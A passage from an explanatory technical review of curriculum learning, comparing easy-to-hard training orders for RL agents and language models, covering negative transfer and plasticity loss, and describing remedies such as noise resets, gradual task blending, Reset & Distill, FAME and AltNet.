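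- knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which the model must work out who is lying, with three to six characters in training and seven to ten in the tests.

The experiments compared random order with four alternatives: one level at a time from easiest to hardest, one level at a time from hardest to easiest, a range that widens from the easiest level, and a range that narrows towards the hardest. Every order was tested with both GRPO and supervised training on worked solutions, and some additional runs used PPO. The total number of updates was the same for every order.

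Training in random order and training from easy to hard gave nearly identical results. On chains of 11 or more steps, the smaller of two Llama models solved 3 per cent of problems before training, 27 per cent after GRPO in random order, and 28 per cent after GRPO from easy to hard. The larger one went from 44 to 87 per cent with either order. The choice between GRPO and supervised training mattered much more, since supervised training sometimes made a model worse at the harder puzzles.

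Answer lengths also hardly changed with the order of training. This is some evidence that easy problems don't teach a general habit of answering briefly, at least on these tasks.

### How both results can be true

The two teams' problems differ most in how well the models could solve them before training. The smallest model in Parashar's experiments initially solved 4 per cent of one-move Blocksworld plans and none of the longer ones. The smaller Llama model in Mordig's solved 95 per cent of one-step arithmetic chains and 39 per cent of five-step chains. If a model already gets some answers right at every level, it receives a training signal from every level and doesn't need easy problems to start learning. This was also the case for MATH in Parashar's experiments, where the untrained model solved 17.6 per cent of the hard problems, and the order made no difference there either.

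How much one level differs from the next probably matters too. In Mordig's arithmetic chains, a five-step problem is a four-step problem with one more sentence, so the method for one works on the other. A one-move Blocksworld problem, by contrast, requires choosing between four possible moves but no planning, and its answer is always too short for the next level. Neither account explains why training in stages helped one model on Countdown and hurt another.

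Stage length is the third difference, and it's difficult to compare because the batch sizes differed. In Mordig's experiments, each stage was one or two passes over that level's problems, or about 2,000 to 8,000 samples. With batches of 256, that made only 8 to 32 weight updates. Parashar's team made 1,600 updates over four levels, with eight samples per update. If the stages were equally long, each had 400 updates and 3,200 samples, which is within Mordig's range for samples but far above it for updates.

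For overfitting, the number of updates is probably the better measure of stage length, because optimisers such as Adam move the weights by about the same amount at each update whatever the batch size. Both teams used learning rates of about one in a million, and comparing their update counts suggests that Parashar's team used longer stages. The comparison is rough, because that team trained a small set of added weights and Mordig's team trained the whole network. Neither team varied the length of the easy stage while keeping the hard stage fixed.

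Mordig and colleagues also note that a curriculum could change how fast a model learns without changing its final performance, an effect they would not see with their fixed budget.

### A second stage with only hard problems

Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested a curriculum in which a model masters a broad set of problems and then trains on those it still can't solve. They trained Qwen-2.5-Math-7B on 40,000 maths problems, which raised its average score on five tests from 35.2 to 65.0 per cent. For the second stage, they selected about 5,700 problems that the trained model had failed on all 20 tries.

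| Second stage | Average over five tests | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0 | 46.7 |
| Hard problems only | 63.6 | 41.7 |
| Easy and hard problems mixed | 63.1 | 40.0 |
| Hard problems with partial solutions | 67.0 | 50.4 |

The AIME is a difficult school competition with 30 problems a year, so a five-percentage-point change equals only one or two problems. Without help, the second stage slightly improved scores on the two easiest tests and lowered them on the harder ones.

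The partial solutions came from worked answers cut into four pieces. The model got between none and all four of the pieces and had to finish the rest. This is the old trick of starting an agent close to the goal, applied to a page of algebra. It gave the model some right answers to learn from, on the same problems that had taught it nothing useful before. So the model's network could still learn, and the missing ingredient was probably success to learn from. (Each problem also appeared several times with different amounts of help, which may account for some of the gain.)

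Wang and colleagues didn't train a model on the hard problems without the first stage, so the small drop isn't evidence of negative transfer from that stage. It does show that training on hard problems after mastering easier ones can fail to improve performance or slightly reduce it.

### Problems that win early

Training on one problem can also harm performance on another in the same batch. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) studied this in three models trained with GRPO on about 40,000 maths problems, without a curriculum. They measured how often a single answer is right and how often at least one of many answers is right. The second measure shows how many problems the model can solve at all.

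A training step on answer y to problem x changes the probability of another answer y′, to another problem x′, by approximately

change in log π(y′|x′) = η × K × A(x, y)

where η is the learning rate, A is the advantage, and K is the dot product of the gradients of log π(y|x) and log π(y′|x′). If K is positive, making y more likely also makes y′ more likely. If K is negative, the step that rewards y makes y′ less likely, which the team call negative interference when y′ is a correct answer.

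They didn't compute K directly, because doing so takes a great deal of computation in a large model. Instead they had each model write four answers to every training problem before training began, then tracked how each update changed the probability of those answers. The updates increasingly lowered the probability of the correct ones. Within a run, checkpoints with stronger interference also had a larger fall in many-try success.

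Problems the model seldom solved to begin with lose out. A problem it solves half the time produces strong advantages in every group, while one it solves once in a thousand tries produces almost none. When training on other problems makes the model even less likely to solve the rare one, little counteracts this. Schaul's team had described a similar winner-take-all effect in much simpler agents.

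The table gives the percentage of test problems solved by the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. SELF is the remedy the team propose.

| Test | One try: untrained / GRPO / SELF | Many tries: untrained / GRPO / SELF |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.9 / 28.0 / 25.8 | 81.8 / 84.8 / 89.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.0 / 14.1 / 14.6 | 67.6 / 58.6 / 72.0 |
| MATH500 | 59.7 / 80.4 / 79.8 | 96.0 / 92.8 / 97.8 |
| Minerva | 11.6 / 29.4 / 30.4 | 66.9 / 60.7 / 71.7 |

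GRPO raised the one-try score on every test but lowered the many-try score on three of the four. Part of the fall on AIME 2025 may only be a loss of lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guesses widely will get some right by chance, and training that narrows its guesses removes those hits.

A method's early advantage in training can also change how a model solves test problems. These Qwen models sometimes solve a problem by writing code and sometimes by reasoning in ordinary language. Ordinary language worked better on the training problems at the start, so training made the model use it more. On the Minerva test, code had worked better at the start, but the model used it less and less, even though some test problems needed it.

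SELF trains only on problems that the model's single most likely answer gets wrong, so easy problems don't compete with harder ones. It also penalizes the model when it stops producing answers it could write before training. SELF raised scores on all four tests when the model had many tries at each problem, and roughly matched GRPO when it had one. Because SELF combines the two changes, it isn't clear how much each contributed.

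The untrained model could already write the answers that were lost, so this is closer to forgetting than to curriculum overfitting. It is still a reason to worry about an easy first stage. During that stage, the entire training signal comes from easy problems, and the model's chances of solving harder ones can gradually fall with nothing to correct them. This remains a prediction because Nguyen and colleagues didn't test a curriculum.

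### Does a larger model keep its plasticity?

The language models in these reinforcement learning experiments have at most 9 billion parameters, and the leading developers' models are presumably much larger. A larger network might avoid the loss of plasticity, one cause of curriculum overfitting. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) tested this in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* with eight language models of between 5 million and 314 million parameters, excluding the table that turns tokens into vectors.

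The models learned to predict the next token in English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, in that order, with 5 billion tokens of each, then repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, the team trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, measured how quickly its errors fell, and discarded the copy. They also cleared the optimiser's averages at the start of every language, so those couldn't cause any decline.

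At first, practice on other languages made most of the models faster at learning Vietnamese. Later it made them slower. The turning point came after the first cycle for the two smallest models, and after the seventh for the one with 83 million parameters. The team fitted a curve to these points:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

where P is the number of parameters and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before learning begins to slow. A model ten times as large lasts about 6.7 times as long. For 1 billion parameters the curve predicts a turning point at about 1.8 trillion tokens, and for 7 billion about 9 trillion. Those figures lie well outside the range of the data, though they agree with earlier work by Springer and colleagues. That work found worse fine-tuning in 1-billion-parameter models after more than 2 trillion tokens and no consistent harm in 7-billion-parameter models after 2 trillion.

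The changes were small, with the largest model's best improvement on Vietnamese just over 1.5 per cent, and the team needed extra measurements to find where each curve turned. No single one of the usual signs of damage explained the decline in every model. More than 95 per cent of the units in one layer of the 53-million-parameter model went dormant, but the 12-million-parameter model lost more plasticity even though its share of dormant units did not grow.

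The team then trained three of the smaller models on all eight languages mixed together, which delayed the loss of plasticity but didn't prevent it. The 27-million-parameter model fell back to its starting level after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages came one at a time.

This was pre-training, with no rewards or exploration, so it is weak evidence about how a policy gets stuck. But it does make lost plasticity an unlikely explanation for the curriculum results. If an answer is about 1,000 tokens long, a run like those in Parashar's experiments involves roughly 100 million tokens, far fewer than the trillions in the fitted curve. The model may well have lost some plasticity in pre-training, but the balanced and staged runs started from the same pre-trained model, so that loss can't explain the difference between them.

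### An old rule in an agent's notes

An earlier task can interfere with a later one even if the model's weights never change. Wu, Passenger and Song (2026) studied agents built on frozen language models in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the agent has to work out the rules by playing. Each game has several levels, and the layout, the objects and the way to win can all change between levels.

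The agent's only memory between turns is the files it writes, which are Python scripts and plain-text notes. A separate log records every move and its result. The team traced these files through seven runs, using Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 5 and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, and examined 689 level changes.

After a change of level, the agents neither rewrote nor reused 74 per cent of the 2,319 scripts they had written before it. When they did rewrite a script, they tended to keep the general rules of the game and replace the details of the old level. They added corrections to their notes without removing the old claims, so the notes only grew. When two claims conflicted, the agents had to go back to the log.

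The most damaging mistake was carrying over a rule that was true on one level but false on the next. In a game called m0r0, the horizontal controls are mirrored. The move that brings two markers together on level 4 pushes them apart on level 5, and the direction flips again on level 6. All three Opus 5 runs took the level 4 direction into level 5. Everything in the log up to that point agreed with the rule, and more practice on level 4 would only have confirmed it.

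Two of the runs then rewrote their scripts to take the direction as an input. On level 6, they tried both directions and found the answer within a few actions. The third run only changed the stored value to suit level 5, used the new value on level 6, and was wrong again. It still cleared all 183 levels across the 25 games, so the outdated rule wasted some moves but didn't stop it from completing any level.

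Wu and colleagues had no agent that started on level 5 without having played level 4, and the agents chose how long to explore, so neither test for curriculum overfitting applies. Repairing a script is also far easier than repairing a network, since the agent can find the faulty line and change it. Even so, an agent can later undo a repair. In another game, a Qwen run's level 2 script took the step size as an input, but when the agent rewrote the script for level 3, it hard-coded the step size as 2.

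## Schedules and resets that prevent or undo it

The simplest way to prevent curriculum overfitting is to end the easy stage before the agent has perfected it. Andreas and colleagues do this by adding longer tasks as soon as the agent's average reward on every current task passes 0.8 out of 1.

### Leaving a stage early

The two-action softmax policy gives a rough idea of how many steps an early exit could save. If the rewards swap, the agent needs as many steps to return to even odds as it spent learning its first preference. The equation z + sinh z = aDT, with aD = 0.1 as before, gives the number of steps T for each level of mastery.

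| Chance of the right action when the stage ends | Steps to learn it, and to unlearn it |
|---|---|
| 80% | 33 |
| 95% | 124 |
| 99% | 541 |
| 99.9% | 5,064 |

Going from 80 to 99.9 per cent on the easy task raises reward by about a quarter but makes recovery roughly 155 times as long. The numbers would differ for a real agent. Andreas's team did not compare thresholds, so it is unclear how much their choice of 0.8 helped.

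After a move up, the rule gives most of the practice to the new tasks because it weights tasks by missing reward. Suppose the agent's reward is 0.85 on each of five old tasks and 0 on each of three new ones. The new tasks then get 80 per cent of the practice, and each old task gets 4 per cent. If the agent begins to forget an old task, the rule gives that task more practice. For example, if its reward there falls to 0.3, the task's share rises to about 16 per cent.

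The limit rises only when the worst task passes the threshold, so a single task that the agent fails to master can keep it on easy material indefinitely, although mastered tasks take up less and less of its practice. A cap on steps per stage would prevent this, but it risks moving the agent on too soon. Tidd's two-legged robots did much worse on gaps, hurdles and stairs when their support faded on a fixed schedule.

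The rule also keeps every harder task out until the agent qualifies. Mixing in some hard tasks from the start has had different results on different problems. With the smallest language model that Parashar's team trained, an even mix of difficulties did much better than separate stages on Blocksworld and much worse on Countdown. The type of agent may matter too. When Andreas and colleagues tuned their baselines, two did best with the stage-advance rule, but one that had to discover its own subtasks did best with every task available from the beginning. In Banyan, variety within a stage reduced the drop at a switch, although the most varied training led to a plateau.

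### Changing the task a little at a time

A designer can also make the switch between stages gradual. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, tested this on long sequences of supervised tasks. They noted that most experiments on loss of plasticity change the task abruptly, and asked how much of the loss this causes.

They used three ways of blending an old task into a new one, each controlled by a number α that rises from 0 to 1 in equal steps:

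- Output interpolation applies when the inputs stay the same and the labels change. The old labels fade into a uniform distribution, in which every answer is equally likely, and then the new labels fade in.
- Input interpolation applies when the labels stay the same and the inputs change. Each input is a weighted average of the old image and the new one.
- Task sampling works for any pair of tasks. A share 1 − α of the training examples comes from the old task and a share α from the new one.

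The argument for small steps is that the network's weights lie in a basin around a low point of the training error, and a small change of task moves that basin only slightly. The weights are still inside it, so gradient descent takes them to the new low point. An abrupt change moves the basin away from the weights, which may then descend into a worse one.

Suppose a network has one weight, with the low point at 10, and gradient descent finds it from anywhere within a distance of 1. A task change that rescales the weight by 1.5 moves the low point to 6.7, leaving the old weight far outside the basin. Rescaling by 1.05 moves the low point only to 9.5, which gradient descent can still reach from the old weight. Nine rescalings by 1.05 add up to slightly more than one by 1.5, and the weight stays in the basin throughout if it is trained to the new low point after each step.

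Liu and Mou prove a general version of this for many weights. The proof assumes that gradient descent settles after every small step, and that each step changes the error from f(x) to f(Wx), where W is a matrix close to the identity. Under these assumptions, the new task always has a solution exactly as good as the old one, and a continuous path connects the two. This guarantee does not extend to a robot moving from sweeping to pushing.

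The experiments support the practical claim for supervised learning. In one, a small network had to learn a new set of random labels for images of handwritten digits in each task. With abrupt changes and no remedy, its accuracy on the training images fell from 100 per cent to chance level after 50 tasks. Output interpolation was better than any of the published remedies tested at preserving the network's ability to learn, although the network lost a little of that ability after task 35. On two text tasks, task sampling matched or beat the best remedies.

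They also varied the step size on the digit task and on one of the text tasks, in which a small language model had to learn a new cipher each time. With abrupt changes, performance dropped noticeably after about 20 digit tasks or 12 ciphers. A step of 0.5 reduced the decline, and a step of 0.02 kept performance nearly perfect throughout.

In the digit task, output interpolation with a step of 0.5 puts only one stage between two tasks, and its labels are uniform, so they contain no information about either task. Training the network to be undecided for that one stage was enough to help. The equivalent for a reinforcement learning agent would be a period of training it to act at random again, which resembles resetting its exploration noise.

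This may not carry over well to a curriculum. The tasks in these tests were all equally hard, and abrupt changes did visible harm only after a dozen or more switches, more than most curricula contain. The data also included the right answers, so the network never had to find them.

Some results suggest that gradual schedules can do harm. Parashar's team tried a cosine schedule that shifts smoothly from easy to hard problems, and their smallest model solved none of the six-move plans, compared with 26.3 per cent when trained on an even mix. In the image experiments of Igl's team, gradually adding training images led to more errors on new images than any other change they tried.

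### Matching the noise to the distance

A schedule can control how widely the agent explores as well as which tasks it sees. With fixed noise, the target-reaching agent in the model of Vastola and Rajan needs exponentially more time the farther it starts from its target. They also worked out the noise that gives the agent the best average return at each point in training. If d is the remaining distance, the best noise along the line to the target has

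variance = d² − (target width)²

and falls to zero once d is smaller than the target width. The agent searches widely while it is far away and narrows its search as it gets closer. The learning time then grows only with the cube of the starting distance. The table applies their formulas to a target in one dimension, with time in arbitrary units and training that ends within a tenth of a target width.

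| Starting distance, in target widths | Time with very little noise | Time with noise matched to distance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 17 |
| 4 | 220 | 37 |
| 5 | 12,000 | 71 |
| 6 | 1.9 million | 120 |

The schedule makes no difference at three widths but a very large difference at six widths, which suggests that it matters most when consecutive stages require very different behaviour. To use the schedule, the agent needs to know the target's distance and direction. A simple noise reset, which sped up learning for the arm with the locked joint, doesn't require this information.

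The model has a single target, so its agent can be slow but can't settle in the wrong place. Adding a second target makes that possible. As an invented example, suppose an earlier stage taught the agent to hit a target that still gives a small reward in the new task, while another target of the same width, six widths away, gives five times as much. In this extended model, an agent with very little noise stays at the low-reward target permanently, while a fresh agent that starts halfway between the two moves to the high-reward one.

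A reset frees the trained agent only if it raises the noise above about 1.7 target widths, because the two peaks then blur into one slope that leads to the rich target. An early stage is therefore most dangerous when its behaviour still earns something on the later task. The pick-and-place robots may be an example, since they could keep collecting the reward for carrying the box instead of putting it down.

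### Reset and Distill

If the harm has already happened, the most direct repair is to start again with fresh weights. The drawback is that the agent loses its old skills. Reset & Distill, the method of Ahn and colleagues, avoids this by using one set of networks to learn and another to remember. For each task, it works as follows:

1. A fresh actor and critic learn the task with ordinary SAC or PPO.
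2. The finished actor, now the expert, acts in the environment to generate a large set of examples, up to a million in the main experiments.
3. A second actor trains to copy the expert on these examples. This actor never interacts with the environment itself. At the same time, it trains on a small store of examples from earlier tasks, so that it keeps those skills.
4. The method adds 10,000 of the new examples to the store, along with the expert's action probabilities.
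5. The first actor and its critic return to random weights, ready for the next task.

The copying step minimises

loss = Σ KL(new expert ‖ copy) + Σ KL(copy ‖ old experts)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first sum runs over situations from the new task and the second over stored situations from earlier tasks. The store contains the old experts' outputs, so the method doesn't need to keep their weights.

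Step 2 is useful even with SAC, which already has a buffer full of experience. Ahn's team found that reusing that buffer could make the copy worse, because many of the stored actions didn't match what the finished expert would do. Generating more examples for the copying step, from 10,000 up to a million, raised the final success rate. Changing the size of the permanent store between 1,000 and 10,000 examples per task made no noticeable difference, so remembering an old task takes little memory.

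The next table shows results on the Hard sequence of eight robot-arm tasks, with SAC first and PPO second. The middle column shows the average change in success rate compared with learning each task from scratch. The last column shows how much success on earlier tasks the agent had lost by the end.

| Method | Change on new tasks | Loss on old tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −0.500 / −0.624 | 0.504 / 0.331 |
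| EWC | −0.457 / −0.676 | 0.512 / 0.281 |
| ClonEx | −0.513 / −0.608 | 0.005 / 0.043 |
| ClonEx with CReLU | −0.558 / −0.610 | 0.067 / 0.003 |
| ClonEx with InFeR | −0.503 / −0.462 | 0.001 / −0.014 |
| Reset & Distill | −0.041 / 0.025 | 0.008 / 0.029 |

The near-zero change on new tasks is expected because each learner starts from scratch. Reset & Distill also let one network retain all eight skills with almost no loss, whereas ClonEx only helped it remember old ones. On the Easy sequence, where SAC rarely suffers negative transfer, Reset & Distill had little advantage over ClonEx when both used SAC.

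### What a fresh network can't have

Ahn and colleagues also tested whether a fresh learner could safely use old knowledge. An older method, Progress & Compress, has a similar pair of networks plus an adaptor, a set of connections meant to speed up new learning by feeding features from the remembering network into the learning one.

The team ran SAC on a sequence of sweeping, pushing past a wall and closing a window, with and without the adaptor and, in each case, with and without resets. Only the version with resets and no adaptor learned to push. The version that reset both the learner and the adaptor at every task switch still struggled.

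This is some of the best evidence about why the sweeping robot got stuck. The learner had fresh weights, so its failure can't be explained by lost plasticity in those weights or by a policy that had come to put too much probability on its old actions. The old features are the remaining candidate explanation. However, the result comes from one sequence and one algorithm, and old features might also push a fresh policy towards old behaviour from the first step.

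Reset & Distill avoids the problem by discarding everything the earlier tasks could have taught the learner. Ahn and colleagues list this inability to use positive transfer as a limitation. It is more serious for a curriculum, because positive transfer is usually the reason for having one. In the set of six environments of rising difficulty, an agent trained only on the hardest had a success rate of 0 per cent. A method that starts afresh at each stage would also begin the hardest environment with an untrained agent.

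The method also requires knowing when one task ends and the next begins. This is easy in an ordinary curriculum, because the designer decides when to switch. It is harder with the gradual changes that Liu and Mou recommend, because a steady blend of tasks has no obvious moment for a reset. A designer probably has to choose between a gradual transition and a reset.

### Trying both starts before training

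Continuing from old weights can help or harm, so one answer is to test the options at the start of each task. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, built a method called FAME around such a test. Like Reset & Distill, it has one network that learns the current task and another that copies each finished learner. When a new task arrives, FAME tries three candidates:

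- the network that has just finished learning the previous task
- the copying network, which holds skills from all earlier tasks
- a network with random weights.

In the robot-arm experiments, each candidate acted for 10 episodes, and the one with the highest return became the starting point. The experience from these trials went into the replay buffer, so the agent could still learn from it. In the video games, a trial lasted 600 or 1,200 steps. If the copying network did best in a video-game trial, the learner kept its own weights and trained for a while with a penalty for departing from that network's policy.

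The table gives the average forward transfer, with an agent that resets before every task as the zero point.

| Benchmark | Keep training the old network | FAME |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, three sequences of ten tasks | −0.265 | 0.022 or −0.003 |
| Freeway, seven modes | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Space Invaders, ten modes | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| MinAtar, three simplified games in random order | 0.13 | 0.16 |

(The two Meta-World figures come from two versions of FAME, which measure the copying error differently.)

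On the robot tasks, the test avoided the harm of plain fine-tuning but did almost no better than a reset. On the Atari games, where each task is a variation of the last, FAME kept most of the benefit that a reset would have lost. Fine-tuning did equally well on Space Invaders, so the test was useful mainly because it let the same method handle both kinds of sequence. The Atari results are averages over only three seeds.

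In the MinAtar runs, games came back several times in each sequence. The test selected the copying network 95.1 per cent of the time when a game was already familiar, and more often selected random weights when a game was new.

A trial at the start measures how well a candidate performs, but a curriculum depends on how fast it will learn. Candidates that perform better at the start usually learn faster, but not always. The trial would correctly reject the two-action agent after a swap of rewards, because it earns less than a random policy. But a robot that has learned to lift a box would probably beat a random robot on a task that still gives some reward for lifting, even if the habit later stops it from putting the box down. On a task with sparse reward, all three candidates might score zero, and the trial couldn't distinguish between them.

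Sun and colleagues also assume that the agent knows when the task changes, and they didn't compare FAME with Reset & Distill. Longer trials didn't always improve forward transfer on MinAtar, which was 0.12 after trials of 300 steps, 0.16 after 600 or 1,200, and 0.14 after 5,000.

### Two networks that take turns

AltNet, the method of Maheshwari and colleagues, avoids the drop in performance after a reset by having one network act while the other, freshly reset, learns. The networks swap roles every 100,000 steps with one update per step, and every 25,000 steps with four.

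The team tested which parts of the method mattered. Shrinking both networks, so that together they had as many weights as one SAC agent, barely changed the results, and using four networks instead of two didn't improve them. Results got worse when the team cut the replay buffer from a million steps to 400,000, and when they stopped the swaps after 400,000 steps, when learning seemed to have levelled off. The agent apparently needs both regular fresh starts and a long record of experience to learn from.

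AltNet also worked with PPO, which has no replay buffer. On a simulated ant-like robot trained for 10 million steps, plain PPO improved and then declined, while AltNet scored nearly twice as much and did not decline. With ordinary resets, performance collapsed because the fresh network had no stored data to learn from. In AltNet, the idle network learned from the active network's steps.

None of these tests involved a change of task, which is a serious gap in the evidence for using AltNet in a curriculum. Just after a switch, the active network has been trained on the old task, and the idle network learns from whatever the active one collects. If the active network never does what the new task rewards, the idle network has no successes to learn from. AltNet should therefore help an agent that has lost plasticity, but it may do nothing for one that has stopped exploring. The long buffer also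 has a drawback after a switch, since Wołczyk and colleagues found that training SAC on experience from old and new tasks together reduced transfer.

### A procedure with a small control run

No published method can determine in advance whether an easy stage will help or harm the next one, but a few short runs can give a good idea. The designer saves a copy of the agent when it first succeeds on about 80 per cent of easy episodes, and another when its performance levels off. The early copy, the late copy and a fresh agent then train on the hard task for a tenth of its budget, with the same settings and several seeds each.

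If the easy stage takes one million steps and the hard stage three million, running three seeds of each agent takes 2.7 million steps, or about two-thirds of the main run. That share rises towards 90 per cent as the hard stage gets longer, so when the hard stage is very long, the test runs need to be shorter or use fewer seeds.

| What the short runs show | What to do next | What this rests on |
|---|---|---|
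| The late copy learns fastest | Keep the full easy stage | Direct evidence that leaving too early can hurt, from Tidd's walking robots |
| The early copy learns fastest | Shorten the easy stage | Reasoning, plus the water-jar experiment on people; untested on curricula for agents |
| The fresh agent learns fastest | Repair the agent or restart it | Direct evidence from robot-arm tasks |
| The fresh agent never succeeds | Don't restart; continue from the better copy | Direct evidence that some tasks need a curriculum; the choice of copy is reasoning |
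| No clear difference | Continue from the early copy, which costs less | Reasoning |

When the fresh agent learns the later task better, it makes sense to try the simplest repair first. Resetting the exploration noise takes one line of code, leaves the network's other weights alone, and worked on the arm with the locked joint. The next option is a new output layer for the critic, which cut the number of harmed task pairs from 19 to 5 in experiments by Wołczyk's team. A full restart is the last resort. If the agent must also keep its easy skills, the copying step of Reset & Distill can preserve them. The evidence supports each repair separately, but the order is a judgement about how much code and retraining each one needs.

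A short run that covers a tenth of the budget can't distinguish an agent that will recover late from one that will never learn. In the two-action example, the experienced agent looked completely stuck for most of its recovery, then switched actions within a few hundred steps. If a copy trails the fresh agent but its success rate is still rising, it makes sense to extend both runs before restarting. If both agents stay at zero, the budget was probably too small or the task too hard, and a longer control run is the only way to find out which.

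For a language model, the control is the same pre-trained model trained directly on the hard problems. Before running it, the designer can sample the pre-trained model at each level of difficulty, which takes much less compute. If the model already solves some problems at every level, the order may matter little, as it did for the six models Mordig's team trained. If it solves none of the hard ones, an easier stage is probably necessary, and the comparison to run is between the early and late copies.
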